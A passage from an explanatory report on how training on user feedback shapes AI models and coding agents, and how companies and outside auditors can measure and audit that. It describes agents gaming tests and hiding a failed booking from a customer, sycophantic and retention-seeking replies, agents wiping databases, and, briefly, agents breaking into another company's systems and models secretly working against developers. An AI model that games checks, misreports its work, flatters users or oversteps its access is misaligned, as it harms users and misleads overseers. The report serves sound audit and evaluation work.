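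At one company, reviewers bore the burden of the extra output. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 programmers at a software firm whose technology chief had called for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, pull requests per programmer had risen to 2.09 times their earlier level. By comparing each person with colleagues in the same months, the researchers estimated that AI had multiplied the number by about 1.5. The extra work seems to have been real, since pull requests got longer and included more new features and bug fixes.

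But the company's total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review filled much of the gap. The company measured merged pull requests, which reflected the extra output but not the strain on reviewers.

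It also changed what the developer of a coding agent could infer from a merge. At the start of the study, a merge usually meant that a person had looked at the work, but by the end that was much less certain. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that programmers later reversed, or in quick follow-up fixes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though neither measure would detect an undiscovered security hole.

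Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related code from 224 organizations and finds that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when contributors are weighted equally, so a few prolific users probably account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review, and that work by people with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than work by core members. A developer could give a merge full weight only when a person left substantive comments or the change passed independent tests.

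### Results that can be checked

Agents have a major advantage over feeds because their work can be tested independently of the user's opinion. A developer can check whether a program produces the right total or a flight booking exists, but no test can establish whether a video was worth watching. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the customer could not see that the booking had failed. A developer with access to the booking system could have checked every confirmation automatically and given the false ones no reward, whatever the customer thought of them.

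Strict human review can also make a signal trustworthy. Becker and colleagues report that the projects in METR's first trial had such high standards that merged work rarely contained mistakes. A merge in one of those projects is a much better training signal than a merge in a project where colleagues approve work without reading it.

Agents can also exploit tests. Jackson and colleagues mention models that split code into absurdly small functions to improve a complexity score. A developer can keep some tests hidden from the agent and replace them often, but no test covers a requirement that nobody thought to write down. A test of whether the supplier delivered the parcel also doesn't check the eleven messages.

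### Waiting, checking a sample and randomizing tasks

Ratings given with hindsight helped in the simulated shops described earlier. For code, hindsight can come from records, such as those of later repairs, instead of opinions. In an invented example, users accept 92% of one agent's changes on the first day, but a fifth of those need repair within a month. Users accept 88% of a slower agent's changes, and 8% of those need repair. After a month, 81% of the slower agent's changes have been accepted and needed no repair, compared with 74% of the first agent's.

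A month may be too short to judge a coding agent's effects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly by early 2025, with similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Automated warnings about the code rose by 30% and its complexity by 41%, and both increases persisted. Further analysis suggested that this build-up slowed later work. Newer models may write tidier code, but a developer would need to follow projects for several months to find out.

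Waiting 30 days for an outcome conflicts with fast training, because a company on Cursor's schedule could replace the model 144 times in that period. A reasonable compromise is to train a second model to predict the 30-day outcome from the change and the user's first reactions. The developer can reward the agent on that prediction immediately, then correct the predictor as real outcomes come in.

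Some faults never appear in the recorded outcomes because nobody notices them. The developer can find these by paying experts to inspect a random sample of finished tasks, including ones the user was happy with. The experts should see the work itself, not just the agent's summary. If they inspect 400 tasks and find serious faults in 48, the estimated rate of serious faults is 12%, give or take about three percentage points, even if users accepted 95% of the work.

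Having experts inspect a small sample of tasks is better for measuring faults than for deterring them. Suppose that hiding a failed step raises the agent's reward by 0.5, and that experts inspect 2% of tasks. The penalty for being caught would have to exceed 25 points (0.5/0.02) to outweigh that gain on average, and rare, very large penalties make training unstable. The developer would do better to use the experts' findings to train an automatic check that covers every task.

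A developer comparing two versions of an agent can randomly assign them to individual tasks as well as to users. In a hypothetical trial, 16 programmers each do 15 tasks. Each person's outcomes vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 1, and people's averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. If half the programmers get each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.28. If each programmer gets both versions, assigned at random by task, it is 0.13, because people are compared with themselves. Randomizing by person would need nearly five times as many people for the same precision.

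METR's difficulty with recruitment needn't arise here, since users have AI help with either version. The user should describe the task before the software assigns a version, so that the choice of task can't depend on the version.

Randomizing by task misses effects that carry over from one task to the next. If one version leaves messy code behind, the other version has to work with it the next day, and the measured difference between them shrinks. The same happens when both versions send work to the same overloaded reviewers. To measure these effects, the developer should assign whole teams to one version for several months, much as in a long-term holdout, and record the time of everyone involved. An agent that saves the author 30 minutes on each change but adds 10 minutes of work for each of two reviewers saves the team only 10 minutes.

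### Rare actions and the KL penalty

For an agent that can delete files or send money, the worst outcomes may be too rare to appear in any average. The KL penalty offers little protection against them, just as it did not stop Meta's chatbot from saying goodbye too often. Suppose that the base model wipes a customer's database in one task in a million (q), and that training raises this to one in a thousand (p). If nothing else changes, the divergence is

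p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats

That is about a fifth of the divergence in the mildest version of the earlier example with plain, warm and flattering replies. Yet at a million tasks a day, the number of wiped databases would rise from one a day to a thousand.

| New frequency of an action that was one in a million | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 |
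| 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 6.2 |

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the best argument for the penalty, which is that it keeps very unlikely outcomes unlikely. The last row of the table supports this, since a small budget rules out an agent that wipes databases half the time. But keeping this action unlikely is not enough, because even one time in a thousand is far too often.

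The developer can learn more from the strength of the penalty, β, than from the total divergence. Under the exact solution given earlier, training multiplies the odds of one action relative to another by exp(reward gap/β). If wiping the database earns 0.7 points more than the safe alternative, its relative odds double at β = 1 and rise about 1,100-fold at β = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore restrains a rare action as long as rewards are bounded, but it also holds back useful changes.

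Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned about the base model, which learned by imitating people. In a situation unlike its training data, even a good imitator can't predict exactly what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. If it gives such an action a one-in-a-thousand chance, an agent can take that action once in a thousand times without diverging from the base model at all. The researchers prove, for an idealized imitator, that an agent can pursue nearly maximal reward in a new situation while diverging from the base model by only a limited amount, and that this limit doesn't depend directly on how much human behaviour the imitator was trained on. Their experiment with a real language model produced bad but not catastrophic behaviour. They propose a base model that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet has a practical way to build the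 version their theory describes.

The occupancy approach of Laidlaw and colleagues measures departures by the situations an agent reaches. The same arithmetic applies if the developer still uses KL, because a ruined database can be a rare situation, just as ruining it can be a rare action.

Ordinary testing can also miss rare failures. If an agent does something harmful in one task in a thousand, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of missing it, and a developer needs about 3,000 tasks to bring that down to 5%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, even when it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts to a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of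 the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to delay a release, provided the test prompts resemble real use.

The developer therefore needs specific prohibitions, preferably enforced outside the model. If the agent's account has no permission to delete the customer's database, the agent can't delete it through that account, whatever its training rewarded. The system can also hold any payment above $500 until the user confirms it. Such rules cover only what someone thought to forbid, so an agent that can't delete a table may still be able to overwrite every row in it. The rules should therefore forbid outcomes, such as losing data, and the developer should keep backups that the agent can't reach.

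## Letting outsiders check how user feedback shapes an assistant

All the checks described so far depend on a developer choosing to run them and acting on the results. Most of what the public knows about the GPT-4o update comes from OpenAI's voluntary account and from employees who talked to reporters. Outsiders studying feeds have faced the same problem for much longer. They have imitated users with scripted accounts, recorded what real users see, run studies jointly with platforms, and relied on laws that require audits.

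### Scripted accounts

A scripted account is a program that uses a website as a person would. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), automated browsers watched videos from one part of the political spectrum, then recorded YouTube's homepage and followed its "up next" suggestions. This method shows what YouTube offers to someone who accepts every suggestion, but not what a person with the same tastes would have watched without those suggestions.

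Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared people's actual viewing with what accounts watched when they followed recommendations. For each of 125 real people, four accounts first watched the same 60 videos from that person's viewing history. One account then continued with the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

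The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the person, and the gap was largest for heavy viewers of far-right channels. When accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist had watched, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

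In early 2023, YouTube's recommender did not push these accounts towards the extremes. The study doesn't show how the recommender behaved before YouTube changed it in 2019, or how it behaves on phones. The accounts also watched each video for only half as long as the person had. Because the 125 people had already been using YouTube, earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that the researchers treated as each person's own.

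An auditor could copy this design to study an assistant's memory by having several accounts hold the same conversations for weeks and then switch to different ones. Scoring the results would be harder than on YouTube, where two accounts can receive the same video and the researchers could look up a political score for most channels. An assistant writes a new reply each time, so the auditor has no common item to compare and has to judge the text itself.

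Replies also depend on how the user words the question. Suppose an assistant flatters in 30% of replies on average, but the rate varies between wordings of the same question with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If an auditor sends one wording 1,000 times, their estimate of the average will typically be off by about 20 points. Sending 100 wordings ten times each takes the same number of queries and reduces the typical error to 2.4 points.

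### Browser extensions and donated data

A scripted account can't show how a feed makes people feel, so researchers need volunteers to study this. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) followed 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X (formerly Twitter) and had installed a browser extension. Whenever a volunteer opened the feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight kinds of hostility to democracy or to the other party. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it contained at least four of these.

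After three days of ordinary use, the extension began moving hostile posts down some volunteers' feeds and adding hostile posts to others', while control groups kept their normal feeds. A week later, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both margins of error nearly included zero.

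This method is attractive mainly because X did not have to cooperate. But the extension could work only with posts that X had already sent. To add hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other volunteers' feeds. The experiment therefore measured how hostile posts affect readers, but not how much weight X gives them or why. It also excluded phones. On one recruitment site, 4,293 people started the screening and only 1,753 got the extension working, mostly because the others had unsupported devices or browsers.

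An assistant gives only one reply, so an extension has nothing to reorder. It could replace a flattering reply with a franker one before the user reads it, but the assistant's record of the conversation would still contain the original, so its next message might refer to praise the user never saw. The extension could instead add a request for candour to each of the user's messages. The record would then match the replies the user read, although an assistant with memory might store the request as the user's own wish.

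Volunteers can also donate past conversations. Posts on X are mostly public, but a conversation with an assistant may reveal a friend's diagnosis without the friend's consent. Volunteers can remove such conversations first, but an auditor would then see far more conversations about coding than about family quarrels. In the analysis of Claude conversations described earlier, problems were much more common in conversations about relationships than in those about software.

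### Studies run with the platform

Only the company that runs a platform can change its ranking for a random group of users and follow them on every device. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook (2020) agreed to do this with outside academics. It promised that they would register their plans in advance, that participants would give explicit consent, and that an independent observer could comment publicly on the process.

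The project included the 2020 chronological-feed experiment described at the start. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chronological feed did not significantly change users' political attitudes or knowledge.

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to the normal ranking to limit false claims of election fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes altered the comparison group and that the study had not reported them. In the study, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one. This is the same difference as the 70% mentioned at the start, which is how much higher the share was in the chronological feed.

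Using another Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency changes caused all of this fall and applied throughout the experiment, then without them the normal feed's share would have been 0.591/0.76, or 78%, of the chronological feed's. The gap would have been 22% instead of 41%.

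That is a rough upper estimate of the distortion. Bagchi and colleagues used a different measure of untrustworthiness, the two periods overlapped only partly, and the supply of election misinformation may also have changed. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the original researchers stand by their results. Jackson adds that a leaked congressional memo, which he helped to write, describes only 12 of the 63 measures, so outsiders can't work out how much of the gap was temporary. Nobody had required Meta to register changes to its ranking, as the academics had done with their plans.

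Silent updates would be an even bigger problem in a joint study of an assistant. On Cursor's schedule of one release every five hours, a 90-day study would span 432 versions of the model. If an update halfway through made the two variants being compared equally candid, the average difference in candor over the study would halve, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that it had been small from the start. They would need a dated log for both groups of every change to the model, its system prompt and its memory.

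### Audits required by law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks they create for society and to undergo a yearly independent audit. Auditors can find a company non-compliant. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting gave Pornhub this rating on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to check all visitors' ages.

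Scott and Jahangir also warn that the published documents don't show whether users are safe, because they measure companies against the risks named in the act. An audit can confirm that a company assessed a risk and did something about it. But the act sets no acceptable rate of flattery, so an auditor of an assistant would have to judge whether the company's own standard is reasonable.

### Outside tests of sycophancy and retention

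Most outside tests of assistants use prepared prompts and no real users. DarkBench, published in 2025, has 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including sycophancy and attempts to retain the user. Language models classified the replies and marked about 13% of conversations as sycophantic, the lowest rate of the six.

ELEPHANT, another test from 2025, gave much less reassuring results. In one part, researchers described a moral conflict to a model twice, once from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were in the right. The design is clever because an assistant that supports each side against the other has failed, so nobody has to decide who was right.

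The two results are compatible because the tests define sycophancy differently and use different prompts, but a company could publish whichever figure looks better. DarkBench's retention category has a similar weakness, because it mainly covers replies in which the assistant presents itself as the user's friend. It would miss an assistant that keeps people talking by adding a new question to every finished answer.

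OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company, except OpenAI's o3. The companies ran the tests through the API, the interface developers use to access a model, with some external safeguards switched off. The ChatGPT app adds a system prompt and may add memory, either of which can change how agreeable the assistant is. An API test can therefore detect a model's tendency toward sycophancy, but it can't measure how often app users encounter it.

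A test from October 2026 used the product itself, though it dealt mainly with teenagers' safety rather than flattery. Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, assessed ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had released in August. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that testers sent over 4,000 prompts from accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. Child psychiatrists decided that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of these before the release, and the teen version did so for 23%. If each prompt got one reply, the margin of error on that ten-point fall is about nine points, so the fall is probably real but could be small.

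The testers also linked 12 teen accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI objected that alerts may take a few hours to start working after a parent links an account. Common Sense Media replied that it had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the features were fully launched. If the accounts were typical, 12 failures out of 12 would suggest that alerts work less than about 22% of the time. But if new accounts behave differently, we can infer little about families that linked their accounts months ago. An auditor should therefore let some accounts age before testing them.

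None of these tests can identify the cause of a problem. The fall in hotline numbers could have come from new written instructions, from training on users' ratings, or from something else. To determine what effect user feedback had, an auditor needs the company's records.

### Which records to request

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update mentions most of the records an auditor would want, so at least one company had them. The account also shows why ordinary safety reports are not enough. According to OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests of deception and false claims mainly to track progress, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

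| Record | What to check | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals, their weights and spread, and divergence from the base model | How much user approval affects training | A signal the company had not disclosed, or no limit on its influence |
| A/B results for every candidate, including rejected ones | Whether usage decides launches | Repeated launches over expert objections without a recorded reason |
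| Plans and results of long-term holdouts | Whether users' lives outside the product got worse | A measured harm that the company ignored, or a broken stopping rule |
| Complaints, ratings and testers' reports | Whether warnings reached the people who approve launches | A recurring complaint that nobody investigated |
| Dated log of models, system prompts and memory features | Whether the auditor tested what users had | An unlogged change during the audit |

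The weights on different signals are misleading without the spread of each signal. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.8 and user approval 0.2, but scores for different replies to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3 for correctness and 1.5 for approval. A typical difference in correctness then changes the reward by 0.24, while a typical difference in approval changes it by 0.30, so approval has more influence on training despite having a quarter of the weight.

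Auditors need to see rejected candidate models because the released ones alone don't show what the company selected for. For example, a company might test 40 candidates in a year and find that usage data and expert testers' judgments conflict on 12 of them. If it followed the usage data 11 times, an auditor could be fairly sure that usage was deciding launches, because a company that gave both equal weight would follow the usage data at least 11 times out of 12 only 0.3% of the time. An auditor who saw only the released models would miss most of these conflicts.

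### Which tests to run

The auditor should write new prompts and keep them private, since a company can train its model to pass a published test. Some prompts can follow ELEPHANT and describe one quarrel from both sides. To check for retention tactics, the auditor could ask a question with a short, complete answer and count how often the assistant tries to prolong the conversation. An assistant trained to keep users might also guess when asked something it can't know, or recommend an upgrade when asked for a paid feature that a rival offers free, so the auditor could test for both.

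The auditor then sends the same prompts to the model before training on user feedback, the model after that training, and the finished product. Comparing the first two comes closest to isolating the effect of feedback, provided nothing else changed between them. If the same training run included other changes, the developer would need to train a second model in the same way but without the user ratings, as in the holdout design described earlier. To reliably detect a rise in flattering replies from 5% to 10%, the auditor needs about 430 independent replies from each model.

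An auditor testing the product should use some new accounts and some with weeks of history, including histories that suggest dependence or poor judgment, because the model in the simulated therapy experiment behaved badly only with susceptible users. The auditor should create these accounts without telling the company, because Bagchi and colleagues warn that social media companies could change their algorithms to look better while they know someone is studying them.

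The auditor should set the thresholds before seeing any results. A reasonable rule would fail the company if flattery rises by more than five points after feedback training and the margin of error excludes zero. A single confirmed case should be enough for some behaviours, such as telling a customer that a failed booking went through or encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts. Such a rare failure may not have come from user feedback, so the auditor should report it first and investigate the cause separately.

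### How many conversations to examine

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of missing it in n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = log(0.05)/log(1 − p)

If a behaviour occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations, an auditor needs 2,995 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, in line with the figure of about 3,000 tasks for agents. Suppose the behaviour occurs only with a known 2% of users, in 5% of their conversations. If they use the assistant as much as everyone else, the overall rate is still 1 in 1,000 (0.02 × 0.05), but an auditor who samples only their conversations needs 59.

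| Goal, with a 95% chance of success | Random conversations | Conversations with the 2% group |
|---|---|---|
| See the behaviour at least once | 2,995 | 59 |
| See it at least five times | about 9,150 | about 180 |

The saving depends on knowing who belongs to the group. This is easy with scripted accounts, because the auditor writes their histories. With real users, finding 59 members of a 2% group means screening about 2,950 people, but screening someone with a short questionnaire takes much less work than reading a long conversation.

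The conversations should also come from many different people. If the auditor takes 3,000 conversations from 100 users, the sample has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including nobody from the 2% group, however many conversations each person contributes.

Reading 3,000 conversations takes a long time, so most auditors would use a language model to flag suspicious ones. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, it will produce about 30 false alarms in a sample expected to contain three real cases, and people then have to read every flagged conversation. If the model also misses a fifth of the real cases, the auditor needs about 3,740 conversations to have the same chance of finding one.

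An audit can find no cases of a problem even when the problem occurs many times a day. An auditor who sees no cases in 3,000 random conversations can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 100,000 cases a day.

### What the arrangements of 2026 cover

In November 2026, OpenAI gave four organizations access to its internal systems, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can get model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. With this access, an assessor could compare a model before and after training on user ratings.

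But their assignments mostly concern other dangers. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after training, so it is the most likely of the four to notice a missing test for sycophancy. ITPro's description of the assignments does not mention thumbs ratings, launch decisions or holdouts.

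The emphasis is understandable after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems over the summer. OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. Whether such assessment covers user feedback depends on what a company counts as a safety control. A cap on the reward from thumbs ratings could qualify, but a team's target for daily active users probably wouldn't.

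As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. These measures could make auditors easier to find and trust, but neither bill, as introduced, directed auditors to examine reward signals or A/B tests.

The DSA could reach further. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks from the service and its algorithms, including harm to users' mental well-being. It will also face a yearly outside audit and possible fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

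It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The designation rests on its search function, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, but an ordinary conversation about a quarrel may involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and they see a case for counting the chat function as one. That seems sensible, since the same model may write replies with and without search. A narrower reading is also possible, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service.

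If the act applies to chat, an auditor would have good grounds to ask how OpenAI uses ratings and return visits, since the act covers risks from a service's design. If it doesn't, the auditor might still examine training on user feedback where it affects search answers, but could miss the personal conversations in which flattery does the most harm.

The act also gives researchers access to data, though this will help less with an assistant than with a feed. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that even researchers without official vetting have a right to data publicly accessible on the service's interface. On X that includes millions of posts, but very few conversations with ChatGPT are public. Researchers who want ratings or experimental results would have to be vetted and show that their project concerns a systemic risk.

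### Privacy, trade secrets and dependent auditors

Many of the records in the table, such as reward weights and launch decisions, contain no user conversations, so a company can't cite users' privacy as a reason to withhold them. Scripted accounts don't expose real users either. Some questions do require real conversations, and users may reasonably object to strangers reading them. For those questions, auditors can ask users for consent, or run their analysis on the company's own computers and take away only totals.

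A company can also use privacy as an excuse to withhold data. In the 2020 election studies, Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that researchers had asked for data on who follows whom and Meta had refused. After a journal had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the company could have provided network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. A regulator or an independent privacy expert should therefore decide whether a refusal is justified.

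A company may also argue that its reward formula is a trade secret. Competitors could learn from the exact weights, and publishing them might help people manipulate ratings. The auditor can instead see the weights in confidence and publish a conclusion, such as that user approval accounts for between a quarter and a half of the variation in reward. The company has a much weaker case for keeping past harms secret, because users have an obvious interest in knowing that a holdout test found more loneliness among users, and a competitor gains little from learning it.

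The hardest objection to answer is that auditors depend on the company. Wagner judged the 2020 studies trustworthy but described them as "independence by permission". The outside academics took no money from Meta and had the final say on methods and interpretation. But Meta paid for the research, kept the raw data, and ruled out experiments that would have required new kinds of ranking. It also guided the order of the work, and the first papers to appear were those its researchers expected to show the smallest effects. Wagner notes that these were also the quickest to finish.

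Who funds an auditor may matter less than who controls its access to the model. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute at Common Sense Media that judged ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", and FTI Consulting gave a failing result to the company it was auditing. These two cases don't rule out financial pressure on other auditors. But an auditor can replace a lost client more easily than it can finish an audit without access to the model.

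OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include useful safeguards, such as conflict disclosures, cool-off periods and a way to resolve disputes, but OpenAI still chose the assessors. A stronger arrangement would have a regulator choose the auditor and pay them from a fee charged to all large developers. The auditor would serve a fixed term that the company can't cut short, and would publish without the company's approval, with only short delays allowed for fixing security flaws.

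Auditors can ask only about records they know exist. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. An auditor should therefore begin by requesting a full list of the company's experiments, datasets and reward signals, with a statement signed by a senior employee that the list is complete. If the auditor later finds a holdout missing from the list, the omission should count as a failure even if the holdout's results were harmless.
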